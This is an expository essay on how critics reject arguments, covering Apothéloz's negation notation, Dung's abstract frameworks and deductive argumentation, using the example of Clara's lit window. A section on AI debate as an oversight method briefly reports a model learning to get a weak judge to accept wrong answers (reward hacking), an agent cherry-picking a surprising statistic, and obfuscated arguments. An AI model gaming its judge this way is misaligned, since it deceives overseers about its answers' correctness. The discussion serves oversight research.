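# Rejecting an argument in formal argumentation and in AI debate

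## Refuting a reason and rejecting an argument

Argumentation is the practice of defending a statement that someone doubts, or might doubt, by giving other statements in its support. Scholars have studied it since Antiquity. Van Eemeren and Verheij recount in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* that work in artificial intelligence has made much of that study formal and computational since the 1990s. There are many ways to object to even a very small argument. Suppose two people walk past a house in the evening, and one of them says, "Clara is at home. There is light from her window."

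This argument has three parts. The claim, or conclusion, is what the speaker wants to establish, namely that Clara is at home. The reason, or premise, is what the speaker offers in support of the claim, namely that there is light from Clara's window. The inference is the step from the reason to the claim. The speaker does not state the inference but trusts her companion to see that the reason supports the claim.

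The companion can object in at least six ways.

| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "That is not her window." | The reason | The claim, and the idea that a light at her window would be a sign of her |
| (b) "She is on holiday." | The claim | The reason: the light may well be on |
| (c) "She leaves the light on when she goes out." | The inference, on a stated ground | The reason and the claim |
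| (d) "A light is no reason to think she is at home." | The inference, on no stated ground | The reason and the claim |
| (e) "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it." | The inference | The reason and the claim, and the critic agrees with both |
| (f) "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what." | The argument as a whole | Each part of it, taken singly |

To refute a reason is to show that it is false, as reply (a) does if the lit window turns out to belong to a neighbour. The speaker can then no longer rely on that reason, though Clara may still be at home, sitting in the dark or at the back of the house. With reply (b), the critic disputes the claim directly and ignores the speaker's reasoning. If Clara is away on holiday, something in the argument is wrong, but the critic has not said what. The lit window may not be hers, or a house-sitter may be in.

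Reply (c) works differently because it removes the light's support for the claim without disputing that the light is on. The light supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely when Clara is in than when she is out. Suppose her window is lit on nine evenings in ten when she is in and on one in ten when she is out. Seeing the light then multiplies the odds that she is at home by nine. But if she has the habit that the critic describes, so that the window is also lit on nine evenings in ten when she is out, seeing the light leaves the odds unchanged.

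A critic who gives reply (d) takes the same view of the odds but offers no habit or anything else to support it. This is a bare rejection. To reject an argument is to refuse it as a whole, typically by denying that the reason supports the claim, and a critic can do that without denying either the reason or the claim. Reply (c) also rejects the argument, but the speaker can check whether Clara really leaves the light on. After reply (d), the speaker can only ask why or start defending the general connection between lights and people.

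In reply (e) the critic also agrees that Clara is at home, perhaps having just rung her doorbell. The speaker and the critic now agree that the light is on and that Clara is at home, and they disagree only about whether the light shows that she is. This disagreement makes no practical difference this evening, but it will matter tomorrow, when the speaker looks up at the window again and draws the same conclusion.

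Reply (f) is unusual because it rejects the argument without locating a flaw. An argument succeeds only if its reason is true and supports the claim. The critic says that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which one. The reason may therefore be false, but the critic has not refuted it.

Reply (f) sounds evasive as an answer to two short sentences, but for a proof of two hundred steps it can be an honest report of where the critic stands. The philosopher Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends something close to it: a person can know that a conclusion is false, and so know that the argument for it is misleading, even when every step seems compelling and they cannot find the flaw. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are an easy case, since hardly anyone who fails to fault them stops believing in motion. Fantl extends the point to controversial matters, such as who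 shot John F. Kennedy, where it is harder to accept. The defence depends on the critic really knowing that the conclusion is false, and a bystander often has no way to check that, because a stubborn person and a well-informed one can give the reply in the same words.

### The unstated rule

Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, which means they leave a part unstated, usually the general rule that links the reason to the claim. Logic alone often does not settle what the missing part is. According to van Eemeren and Verheij, most theorists hold that the analyst must also look at the context and work out what the arguer is committed to. In Clara's case, the rule "whenever there is light from her window, Clara is at home" would make the argument deductively valid, but it would be false if Clara ever went out and left a lamp on, and the speaker probably never meant anything so strong. "When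 there is light from her window, Clara is usually at home" is fairer to the speaker. The reason and this weaker rule can also both be true on an evening when Clara is out.

Once somebody writes the rule down as a second premise, the critic who gave reply (d) can deny that premise, and what was a rejection of the argument becomes an attack on one of its reasons. The difference between refuting and rejecting therefore depends partly on which premises are written down, but not entirely. With the weaker rule, a critic can accept every written premise and still deny that they settle where Clara is tonight. The extra premise also doesn't help the critic who gave reply (f), who now has one more place where the flaw might be.

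### What formal argumentation does

Formal argumentation is the branch of AI that represents arguments and the attacks between them mathematically, and computes which arguments someone can accept together. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, state the underlying question as "Given all the arguments, what should you believe?" A formal argumentation system must define how to construct arguments, how counterarguments attack them, and how an argument can survive an attack. Typically, it chains premises and rules into arguments, identifies conflicts between them, and then computes which arguments are acceptable.

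Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, distinguishes three kinds of attack by the part of the argument each one targets. An undermining attack contradicts the argument's reason, as reply (a) does. A rebutting attack contradicts its claim, as reply (b) does. An undercutting attack contradicts its inference, as reply (c) does, by supporting the conclusion that the rule does not apply in this case. Rebutting and undercutting attacks work only against defeasible inferences, which make a claim plausible without guaranteeing it, as the step from the light to Clara does.

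A small case can be computed by hand. The speaker argues from the light, the critic counters that Clara leaves the light on when she goes out, and a third person adds that she gave up this habit when she saw her electricity bill. A common rule labels an argument "in" when every argument that defeats it is "out", and "out" when at least one argument that defeats it is "in". If all the attacks succeed, the argument about the bill is in, because nothing attacks it. The argument about the habit is therefore out, and the speaker's argument, which was out before the third person spoke, is in again. The two arguments labelled "in" form an extension, a set that the system allows someone to accept together. Acceptance in these systems is always provisional, because new information can bring new attacks.

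Programs now do this routinely. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) use an argumentation engine to grade language models on twelve kinds of task. In one, the model has to find where the support for an unaccepted claim fails and which counterarguments are responsible. When they trained a small model with the engine's verdicts as its reward, the share of new problems it solved completely rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent.

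In all three kinds of attack, the attacker is itself an argument, and its conclusion contradicts a definite part of its target. Replies (a), (b) and (c) fit this description. The others fit less easily because reply (d) gives no reason, reply (e) endorses the claim of the argument it rejects, and reply (f) targets no definite part. Linguists had already catalogued several forms of rejection. In *Can AI Models Capture Natural Language Argumentation?*, Amgoud and Prade (2012) compared these forms with the usual AI models of argument and found that the models could not express all of them.

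### What AI debate is for

AI debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. A human reader may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, but a second system that wins only if the first one loses has an incentive to find the flaw and point it out. The proposal rests on their claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

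*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science, which involves many decisions that nobody spelled out in advance. The agent should not, for instance, calculate hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then build the analysis around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. In a debate, an opposing system picks out a suspect part, and the two systems argue about that part, then about some part of it, and so on until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

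The fault in this example is the same kind as the one in reply (c). The surprising statistic may be correct, and so may the claim the agent bases on it. But a search through hundreds of subpopulations will turn up surprising numbers by chance, so finding one is poor evidence for the claim. If the number is correct, an opponent who could dispute only the number could not object to the argument. Li and colleagues also describe a known obstacle to debate called the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false claim in which neither debater can find the faulty step. An honest debater who faces one can only give reply (f).

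Some evidence suggests that the method helps people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, and arranged for about half to start from a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while an exchange with a single AI advocate for one answer did not improve it. Results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges.

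Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker AI judged its solutions and a critic argued that each one was wrong. Without the critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. With the critic, peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher and lasted through much more training.

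### Three test questions

Formal systems and debate protocols have different purposes, but both must handle objections, and the same three questions apply to both.

The system can express a reply if it has a move or formula that conveys exactly what the critic said. Suppose the argument consists of the two sentences about Clara, and a critic can object only by asserting that a statement is false. Then a critic who wants to give reply (d) must either keep quiet or deny something that may well be true.

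A system needs to distinguish the six replies as well as accept them. If it records only that one argument attacks another, and not which part it attacks, then the replies about the wrong window, the holiday and the habit of leaving the light on all have the same form. Yet the speaker would answer the first by counting windows, the second by telephoning Clara and the third by asking about her habits.

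One test of a system is whether it gives the right verdict on both the claim and the reason. Suppose the critic is correct and nobody adds anything further. After reply (a), the reason is false and the claim is merely unsupported. After reply (b), the claim is false but the reason may still be true. After replies (c) and (d), the reason stands and the claim is open. After reply (e), both stand. After reply (f), nobody should rely on the argument, but neither the claim nor the reason has been settled. It is easy to make the mistake of inferring that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad. A debate judge who does this will vote against a true answer when its defender argues for it badly.

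A judge can also make the opposite mistake, treating an argument as good because its conclusion is true, and some protocols accept this by design. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decides whether the solver wins based on the final answer, not the reasoning, and the critic's reward falls as the solver's rises. A critic who truthfully reports that the answer is right but the working does not show it (reply (e)) therefore gets no reward if the judge believes the report. This does little harm for competition-style problems with a single final answer. It would do more harm in the social science project, where much of the checking is about whether the analysis supports the conclusion.

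## Two kinds of negation in everyday argument

The dialogue about Clara goes back to the linguist Jacques Moeschler, who in 1982 discussed the same argument about a man called Anthony. Moeschler described three ways to refute it, which correspond to replies (a), (b) and (c). In his version of reply (c), Anthony is absent-minded and may have forgotten to turn off the light. In *The function of negation in argumentation* (1993), Apothéloz, Brandt and Quiroz, who studied how people quarrel in actual conversations, found Moeschler's list too coarse. They thought earlier research had concentrated on how people justify claims and neglected how people oppose them.

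### Four conditions for accepting an argument

On their account, anyone who accepts an argument implicitly grants that its reason is plausible, is relevant to the claim, supports the claim rather than counting against it, and is complete, meaning that the speaker has not overlooked some more decisive consideration. A counter-argument denies at least one of these conditions.

A critic can challenge the plausibility of a reason. For example, someone says that Mary was in a very bad mood because she didn't smile all evening, and a critic answers, "Mary? She didn't stop laughing." The critic denies the reason but doesn't dispute that not smiling all evening is a sign of a bad mood. Reply (a), "That is not her window," is the same kind of objection.

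The example for completeness is the advice "You should buy the same car as Peter. It is extremely comfortable." The critic answers that the car is much too expensive. She grants that it is comfortable and that comfort is a reason to buy a car, but she thinks the price matters more. Whether the speaker concedes depends on how he weighs comfort against price, so the two may still disagree even when they accept all the same facts.

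Suppose a student says he won't take an exam because he didn't prepare for all the questions, and a friend replies that this is no reason not to take it. She could equally have said "So what?" She is disputing the relevance of his argument, since she accepts that he is underprepared but doesn't count it as a reason for or against taking the exam.

In the last example, someone says that *A World Apart*, Chris Menges's film about apartheid, is not very good because it teaches us nothing new about apartheid. The critic replies, "That's precisely what makes it good." He accepts the reason and its relevance but draws the opposite conclusion. He will usually have to argue for that conclusion, since few listeners will see at once why teaching them nothing new makes a film better.

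Apothéloz, Brandt and Quiroz, in *Champ et effets de la négation argumentative* (1992), quote a French radio debate from September 1988 about the same film. The presenter argued that Menges had avoided dividing his characters into good and evil, because the white police chief would like to save a young woman and the white headmistress would like to help a girl. Two guests accepted this description of the characters but said it showed the opposite, that Menges had divided them in exactly this way. The presenter then offered a new reason, that the police chief is less violent than his deputies.

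The 1992 paper also gives one argument that a critic can answer in all four ways: "You won't like this book, since you haven't seen the film." The critic can say that of course she has seen the film (plausibility), or that books and films are completely different things (relevance). She can say that the book is a love story and she likes all love stories (completeness). Or she can say that books always disappoint her when she has seen the film first, so not having seen it is a good sign (orientation).

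The example of Clara's window shows how the conditions differ. The reason is plausible if the light really comes from her window. It is relevant if seeing the light changes the odds that she is at home, and it points towards the claim if it raises them. It is complete if nothing else outweighs it. If the light multiplies the odds by nine, and the news that she is on holiday divides them by thirty, the reason is still relevant and still points towards the claim, but it is not complete.

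Stated in terms of odds, the conditions overlap, because any reason that points towards a claim is also relevant to it. Relevance therefore adds nothing to the test for accepting an argument, but it still helps to sort objections. It separates critics who think the reason makes no difference from those who think it counts the other way. Apothéloz and colleagues do not state the conditions in terms of odds, and odds fit the car example badly. The price matters because of what the buyer wants, not because it is evidence about anything.

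The odds also give reason to doubt one of their classifications. They hold that the reply about Anthony's absent-mindedness disputes both completeness and relevance, because it introduces a new reason against the conclusion and uses it to show that the light is irrelevant. But absent-minded people are not out more often than anyone else. Anthony's absent-mindedness makes the light weaker evidence that he is home, but is not itself evidence that he has left, so the reply seems to dispute only relevance.

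### Objections that are not counter-arguments

In their 1992 paper, Apothéloz and colleagues define the operation behind every counter-argument as the inverse of justification, which makes a conclusion less credible indirectly, by way of the reasons. They therefore do not count merely answering "That's not possible" to the claim that Anthony is at home as a counter-argument, because it challenges neither the light nor the connection between the light and Anthony. Reply (b), "She is on holiday", does count, because the holiday is a new reason that competes with the light.

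They also leave out two kinds of objection that bypass the reasons. One is to claim a misunderstanding. A critic might answer the statement "Women have a logic of their own" by saying that she defines logic differently. The other is to discredit the speaker, such as by telling him that he knows nothing about the subject and should keep quiet. In the radio debate, one participant conceded that the film's message was simple, and another added that it was for a simple audience. The first participant told the second not to exaggerate, which was a comment on him and not on the film. Such moves can be used against almost any remark, even an invitation to go skiing. A person can answer it with "Who do you think you are?", although it contains no reasons to attack.

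Other scholars define counter-argument more broadly. A dictionary of argumentation published by ICAR, a French language-research laboratory, counts even a "No!" or a dismissive gesture as a counter-argumentative move. That is reasonable for describing conversations, but the narrower definition is more useful for finding out which part of an argument has failed, because it picks out replies that can show this, which a "No!" does not.

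### Negating a content and negating a function

In 1989 Apothéloz published a catalogue of counter-arguments with a notation for writing them down. Amgoud and Prade (2012) explain the notation in *Natural language argumentation in face of AI models*. The formula C(x) : R(y) means "y is a reason for concluding x". Here x and y are contents, typically statements, and C and R are functions, the roles of conclusion and reason that the contents play. If h is "Clara is at home" and l is "there is light from her window", the speaker's argument is C(h) : R(l).

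Because x is normally a statement, advice must first be rephrased as one. Someone who advises a friend against a car because it uses too much petrol has not asserted a conclusion that could be true or false. Apothéloz and colleagues restate the advice as the conclusion that buying the car is not in the friend's interest. The friend attacks this conclusion by replying that, according to the salesman, the car needs only eight litres per hundred kilometres.

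The notation has two places for a minus sign on each side. It can stand in front of a content or in front of a function, and the meaning changes:

- R(−l) offers the absence of light as a reason. −R(l) denies the light the role of a reason, and the light may well be on.
- C(−h) draws the conclusion that Clara is not at home. −C(h) withholds the conclusion that she is at home, and she may well be there.

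Amgoud and Prade compare this to the distinction in logic between ⊢ ¬p (not-p is provable) and ⊬ p (p is not provable). For example, neither Euclid's parallel postulate nor its negation follows from his other axioms. Proving that the postulate doesn't follow from them is a definite result, but it doesn't show that the postulate is false. Similarly, the critic who gives reply (d), "A light is no reason to think she is at home", makes a definite claim about the light but leaves open where Clara is.

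### Two arguments and two rejections

Putting a minus sign in front of C, R, both or neither gives four forms. Amgoud and Prade illustrate them with a conversation between four people about Clara. The table shows the speakers' remarks, slightly adapted.

| Form | Reading | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(x) : R(y) | y is a reason for concluding x | "She is at home. There is light from her window." | Argument |
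| −C(x) : R(y) | y is a reason against concluding x | "But she is on holiday!" | Argument |
| C(x) : −R(y) | y is not a reason for concluding x | "Light from the window does not mean that she is at home." | Rejection |
| −C(x) : −R(y) | y is not a reason against concluding x | "Being on holiday does not mean that she cannot be at home." | Rejection |

A speaker who uses either of the two forms with a plain R gives a reason, and so makes an argument, while one who uses −R only refuses to count something as a reason. The person who makes the last remark in the table is only trying to remove an obstacle to thinking that Clara is at home, and has given no grounds for thinking that she is.

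Negating the contents x and y as well brings the number of forms to sixteen. The most important additional form is C(−x) : R(y), "y is a reason for concluding not-x", which is easy to confuse with −C(x) : R(y). If one person in three spends their holiday at home, the news that Clara is on holiday is a good reason to stop concluding that she is at home, but a rather weak reason to conclude that she is away.

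A content can also be a whole argument or a whole rejection. Apothéloz held that a person who rejects an argument gives a reason for suspending its conclusion, which is written −C(h) : R(C(h) : −R(l)). In the example, the fact that the light is not a reason to conclude that Clara is at home is itself a reason against concluding it. This explains how the friend's answer about the exam can be a counter-argument although she mentions no new fact. Apothéloz's view is convincing when the rejected reason was the only support for the claim. But a critic who has just rung Clara's doorbell and found her at home can reject the argument from the light without wanting anybody to suspend the conclusion.

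The notation has no rule for deciding when y really is a reason for x, whereas the usual AI models require the reason to logically imply the conclusion. *Foundations for a Logic of Arguments* (Amgoud, Besnard and Hunter, 2017), a later work that turns rejections into formulas, also drops that requirement.

### The square of opposition

Since Aristotle, logicians have arranged certain groups of four statements in a square. The standard example has "every S is P" and "no S is P" at the top, with "some S is P" and "some S is not P" below them. Amgoud and Prade, in *Towards a Logic of Argumentation*, put the four argumentative forms in the same positions:

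| y is a reason for concluding x | y is a reason against concluding x |
|---|---|
| **y is not a reason against concluding x** | **y is not a reason for concluding x** |

Four relations must hold in such a square.

1. Statements in diagonally opposite corners are negations of each other. They are here by construction, because each pair differs only in the minus sign in front of R.
2. The two upper statements cannot both be true, but they can both be false. If the light is a reason for concluding that Clara is at home, it is not also a reason against concluding it. That today is Tuesday is neither.
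3. Each upper statement entails the one below it. If the light is a reason for the conclusion, then by the previous relation it is not a reason against it. The right-hand side works in the same way.
4. The two lower statements can both be true, as they are of Tuesday, but they cannot both be false. If they were, both upper statements would be true.

So given the diagonals, nearly all the rest of the square depends on the assumption that nothing can be both a reason for a conclusion and a reason against it. Amgoud and Prade also require that the argument not contradict itself, so x and y must be compatible. The traditional square needs a similar assumption, that there is at least one S, because logicians today count "every S is P" as true and "some S is P" as false when there are no S.

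The assumption that the two upper statements cannot both be true depends on what "reason" means. A restaurant being full is a reason to eat there, because the food is probably good, and a reason not to, because there will be a wait. If a reason is any consideration that counts for something, both upper statements can be true and the square fails. The square holds if "reason" refers to the direction in which a fact points on balance. Odds work this way, since the same fact cannot both raise and lower them.

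Constantin Salavastru had already built a square from these forms in a 2007 book, but with the upper and lower corners exchanged. This reverses the entailments, so that whatever is not a reason against a conclusion has to be a reason for it. Amgoud and Prade refute this with an example. Paul's being French is not a reason against concluding that he is smart, but it doesn't follow that it is a reason for concluding that he is. The opposite entailment does hold. If his nationality were a reason for thinking him smart, it would not be a reason against.

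They suggest that Salavastru may have misread Apothéloz's remark that rejecting an argument gives a reason for suspending its conclusion. In that remark, the reason for suspending the conclusion that Clara is at home is that the argument fails. The light doesn't become a reason against that conclusion.

Salavastru also translated his square into propositional logic, where "y is a reason for concluding x" became "if y then x", and "y is not a reason against concluding x" became "y and x". These formulas make a perfect square, but they misrepresent arguments. If Paul happens to be French and smart, then "if Paul is French, he is smart" is true in propositional logic, so his nationality counts as a reason for concluding that he is smart. The problem is worse for rejection, because "if y then x" is false only when y is true and x is false. A critic who denied that the light was a reason would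 therefore have to assert that the light was on and Clara was out. Reply (e), in which the critic agrees that she is at home, would be a contradiction. Amgoud and Prade conclude that propositional logic is not expressive enough for reasoning about arguments.

Amgoud and Prade's translation of the corrected square into a richer logic does not fit their own example about Paul. In the translation, "y is a reason against concluding x" means that y is conclusive neither for x nor for not-x. Paul's nationality is conclusive neither way, so it would be a reason against concluding that he is smart, and the sentence about him that they used against Salavastru would be false. It would also follow, oddly, that a reason for concluding that Clara is out is not a reason against concluding that she is in. Salavastru's entailments fail on either reading, but the example of Paul works only on the informal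 one.

### Where the six replies fit

Reply (d) is the rejection C(h) : −R(l) and nothing more.

Reply (e), "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it", combines the same rejection with the statement h. The two are compatible because the minus sign applies to R and not to either of the contents. Amgoud and Prade give a similar example, in which one person says that Clara will fail her exams because she did not work hard, and another answers that she will fail them because of stress. But this example mixes cause with evidence, since stress may be what causes her to fail while her idleness is still good evidence that she will. The reply about the light is a cleaner case because it concerns only evidence.

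In reply (a), "That is not her window", the critic negates a content and offers that negation as a reason to suspend the conclusion. This is written −C(h) : R(−l).

Reply (b) is ambiguous. If v stands for "Clara is on holiday", a critic who means that she is away argues C(−h) : R(v). Amgoud and Prade interpret nearly the same words more cautiously, as −C(h) : R(v), because their speaker doesn't know whether Clara is at home. The listener can't tell from the words alone which argument the critic has given, and has to ask or guess.

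In reply (c), "She leaves the light on when she goes out", the critic argues for a rejection. If k stands for her habit, the formula is C(C(h) : −R(l)) : R(k), meaning that the habit is a reason for concluding that the light is not a reason. Reply (d) is the inner part of this formula without any support. Such replies can also be written differently. In an example from Amgoud and Prade, someone argues that Paul is in his office because his car is in the car park, and a critic replies that the car is there because it has broken down. They write the critic's reply as an argument against concluding that Paul is in his office, with the whole explanation of the parked car as its reason.

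Reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", fits none of the forms. To write any of them down, the critic must decide where the minus sign goes, and this critic cannot. Her position is a disjunction (either the reason is false or it does not support the claim), and the notation has no sign for "or". The reply doesn't match any of the counter-arguments that Apothéloz and colleagues base on their four conditions either, because each of those denies a particular condition, and she claims only that the argument fails at least one. Nor is she discrediting the speaker, because the only inability she mentions is her own.

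Adding a sign for "or" would be simple, but the formula for a long proof would have to list every premise and every inference as a possible mistake. It would correctly record the critic's position, but it would not help anyone find the actual mistake.

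## Abstract and deductive argumentation

Apothéloz's notation records what each speaker has said but provides no procedure for working out who is right. The most influential formal model of argument, introduced by Dung (1995) in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, determines which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. It takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given and ignores their content and internal structure.

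### Arguments as points and attacks as arrows

Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. On paper, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow from the attacker to its target. Dung then defines several conditions that a set S of arguments can meet:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to S if S attacks every argument that attacks it. S is then said to defend it.
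- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is complete if it is admissible and also contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded set is the smallest complete set.

One can find the grounded set of a small framework by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding the arguments that these defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

Dung's first example illustrates a principle he sums up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Two people whose countries are at war argue about which government is blocking negotiations. He blames her government because it does not recognise his. She answers that his government does not recognise hers either, and he replies that hers is a terrorist government. His first argument and her answer attack each other, and his second argument attacks her answer. Nothing attacks his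 second argument, so it is in the grounded set, and so is his first argument, which it defends. The admissible sets are the empty set, each of his arguments alone, and both together, but only the last is complete.

The drawing of this example uses the same kind of arrow for two different things. The two arguments about recognition blame opposite sides. The remark about terrorism is meant to justify his government's refusal to recognise hers, so that the rule "whoever causes a deadlock is responsible for it" no longer applies.

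Dung deliberately ignored the structure of arguments, which made his theory very general. He showed that several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information are special cases of it, and that it also captures solutions from game theory. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, credits the framework with making it possible to compare such systems precisely.

### The replies about Clara as arrows

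Let s be the speaker's argument, "Clara is at home. There is light from her window." A critic who gives reply (a), "That is not her window", adds a point with an arrow to s. Nothing attacks the new point, so the grounded set contains it and leaves s out. Reply (c), "She leaves the light on when she goes out", produces the same graph and the same result, and so does reply (d), "A light is no reason to think she is at home", if anyone draws it as a point at all. A reader could not tell the three replies apart from the graph alone.

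With reply (b), "She is on holiday", the argument from the holiday and the argument from the light attack each other if neither is stronger. Dung's example of this pattern is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and so presumably not one. In this pattern, the complete sets are the empty set and each argument on its own, and the grounded set is empty.

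Reply (e), "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it", needs two points in the graph if the critic has just rung Clara's doorbell. One is the rejection, which attacks s, and the other is the critic's own argument from the doorbell. The grounded set contains both. But the graph doesn't record that the doorbell argument has the same conclusion as s, so it doesn't show that the speaker and critic agree about where Clara is. It also doesn't determine whether the light is on, because the framework accepts or leaves out whole arguments and doesn't represent their reasons.

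Reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", is easy to draw because an arrow never has to point at a particular part of its target. For the same reason, the drawing cannot show that the other critics have found a flaw and this one has not.

### A bare rejection wins automatically

Suppose the critic gives reply (d) and the speaker has no answer. In the graph, the bare rejection now attacks s and is itself unattacked. Every set defends an unattacked argument, because there is no attacker to counter, so every complete set contains the bare rejection and none contains s, and the critic wins without giving a reason. Müller and colleagues point out that complete sets must include all unattacked arguments, whereas admissible sets need not include any, and they use this difference to let someone doubt an argument that nobody has attacked. Requiring only admissibility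 does not help the speaker here, since no admissible set contains s either.

The speaker can answer with evidence that people usually switch off the lights when they go out. The critic can reject that evidence in the same way, which removes it from every complete set too. If whoever speaks last wins, and a rejection without reasons counts as a reply, the more stubborn person wins.

One defence of the framework is that reply (d) should not be a point. Amgoud and Prade describe formal AI models as ones in which arguments are reasons that support claims and other arguments attack them, and reply (d) offers no reason. But leaving it out has a cost too, since the speaker then wins as if nobody had objected. There are at least two other options:

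| How to draw the bare rejection | Grounded set | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | The speaker's argument | The objection counts for nothing |
| An unattacked point that attacks s | The rejection | The critic wins |
| A point that attacks s and that s attacks back | Empty | Stalemate |
| A point that attacks s and also itself | Empty | The rejection blocks s but nobody accepts it |

The self-attacking point lets an objection without support cast doubt on an argument without becoming something that people must believe. But an argument that attacks itself normally undermines its own case, and reply (d) is not incoherent. The result also depends on a disputed feature of Dung's definitions. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), Lydia Blümel notes that one can regard a self-attacking argument as no real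 threat to its target, and describes definitions on which an argument needs no defence against such an attacker. On those definitions, s would be acceptable again and the bare rejection would have no effect.

The framework does not determine which row of the table is right. In *Abstraction in Argumentation*, Prakken and de Winter warn against translating an everyday example directly into a graph without first saying what the arguments contain. In a medical example they take from Hunter, one argument concludes from a patient's symptoms that he has a cold, and the other says that influenza is a possible diagnosis because it is common at the moment. Hunter draws a single arrow from the influenza argument to the cold argument and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. When Prakken and de Winter try to fill in the details, they find no reading that fits both the arrow and the probabilities.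 If influenza blocks the step from the symptoms to a cold, the arrow is right, but the probabilities make no sense, because Hunter equates an argument's probability with that of its premises and the premises of both arguments are certainly true. If the arguments are about which of the two illnesses the patient has, their conclusions contradict each other, so the attack runs both ways.

Another remedy is to give every statement and every rule its own point in the graph. Wyner, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2015) propose this in *Senses of ‘argument’ in instantiated argumentation frameworks*, objecting that a single point can otherwise stand for one reason for a claim, a chain of reasoning that leads to it, or all the reasoning for and against it. The denial that the light is on and the denial that Clara is at home then become different points, so replies (a) and (b) no longer look alike. But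 only those two points can attack the rule that leads from the light to Clara, so a critic who grants that the light is on and that she is at home still cannot attack the rule.

### Arguments as proofs

Deductive argumentation also specifies exactly what an argument contains. *Logical Argumentation* (Besnard and Hunter, 2008) defines an argument as a set of statements, called its support, together with a claim. The support must meet three conditions.

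1. It is consistent. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so without this condition any contradiction would be an argument for any claim. Besnard and Hunter give an example in which two contradictory statements would prove that the speaker is the Pope.
2. It entails the claim, so the claim cannot be false if every statement in the support is true.
3. It is minimal, so that no smaller part of it would be enough. "I am retiring, and if I retire I must quit my job" is an argument for "I must quit my job". It stops being one if the speaker adds that he likes paprika.

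The second condition rules out most everyday arguments as stated. Besnard and Hunter consider the argument that Chemnitz cannot host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. The conclusion does not follow logically until somebody adds that a small city is not a major city, although the argument seems complete without this premise.

The speaker's argument about Clara has the same gap. Let l be "there is light from her window" and h be "Clara is at home". The statement l does not entail h, so the speaker needs the hidden rule l → h, "if there is light, Clara is at home". The deductive argument has the support {l, l → h} and the claim h.

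To attack such an argument, a critic needs another argument whose claim contradicts something in the first one's support. Besnard and Hunter call the most direct attacks of this kind "undercuts", but here they count as undermining attacks because they target premises. A direct attack on the argument about Clara can have one of three claims: that l is false, that l → h is false, or that l and l → h are not both true.

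### The case for a hidden premise

On this model, rejecting an argument means denying its hidden premise. There is a strong case for this view, because a deductive inference preserves truth. As Prakken says, someone who disagrees with the conclusion of a deductive argument has to deny one of its premises. If a critic grants that there is light, and that if there is light Clara is at home, but still doubts that she is at home, it is hard to know what else to tell him. The critic who gives reply (d) must therefore think that the rule is false, and he seemed to be denying something other than a statement only because the speaker had left the rule unstated.

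The view also has practical advantages. It requires no special kind of attack on inferences. It also gives the speaker and the critic a definite statement to argue about, so neither can rely on a vague sense that the light does or does not "show" something.

Prakken discusses a dispute that tests this view. One person argues that newspapers may not publish information about a politician's health, because nobody may publish private information about someone without their consent. The other accepts the principle and all the facts but rejects the conclusion, because the politician is a cabinet minister and the illness might affect his work. A defender of the deductive model would say that the second person never really accepted the principle, since she thinks it has an exception for ministers. Prakken agrees that this is sometimes the best analysis but doubts that it always is. People often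 reason with rules of thumb whose exceptions nobody has listed, and they can accept such a rule while refusing to apply it in a particular case.

For many arguments, a defender could reasonably answer that a rule with unlisted exceptions is just a badly written premise, but this answer does not help with a critic who agrees with the conclusion.

### Denying the rule says too much

This problem comes from the meaning of "if" in classical logic, which also undermined Salavastru's version of the square of opposition. Denying l → h means asserting "l and not h", which here says that the light is on and Clara is out. On the deductive model, the critic who gives reply (e) must deny the rule but also asserts h, so he contradicts himself.

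Nobody would hear a contradiction in what he actually said. The support of an argument must be consistent, so he cannot combine his two statements in one argument.

In Besnard and Hunter's model, a critic can agree with a claim while attacking an argument for it if he attacks the reason. They point out that "β and not α" supports an attack on the argument from α and α → β to β. Reply (a) can take this form, as in "That is not her window, but she is at home." A critic who denies the rule, α → β, cannot also agree that she is at home, because the denial entails that she is out.

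Reply (d) is consistent, but the model represents it incorrectly. The set {¬(l → h)} meets all three conditions for supporting the claim ¬(l → h), so a critic can use a bare denial as an argument for itself. The set also entails ¬h. A critic who says that a light is no reason to think that Clara is at home therefore gets a deductive argument that she is out, when reply (d) should leave open whether she is at home.

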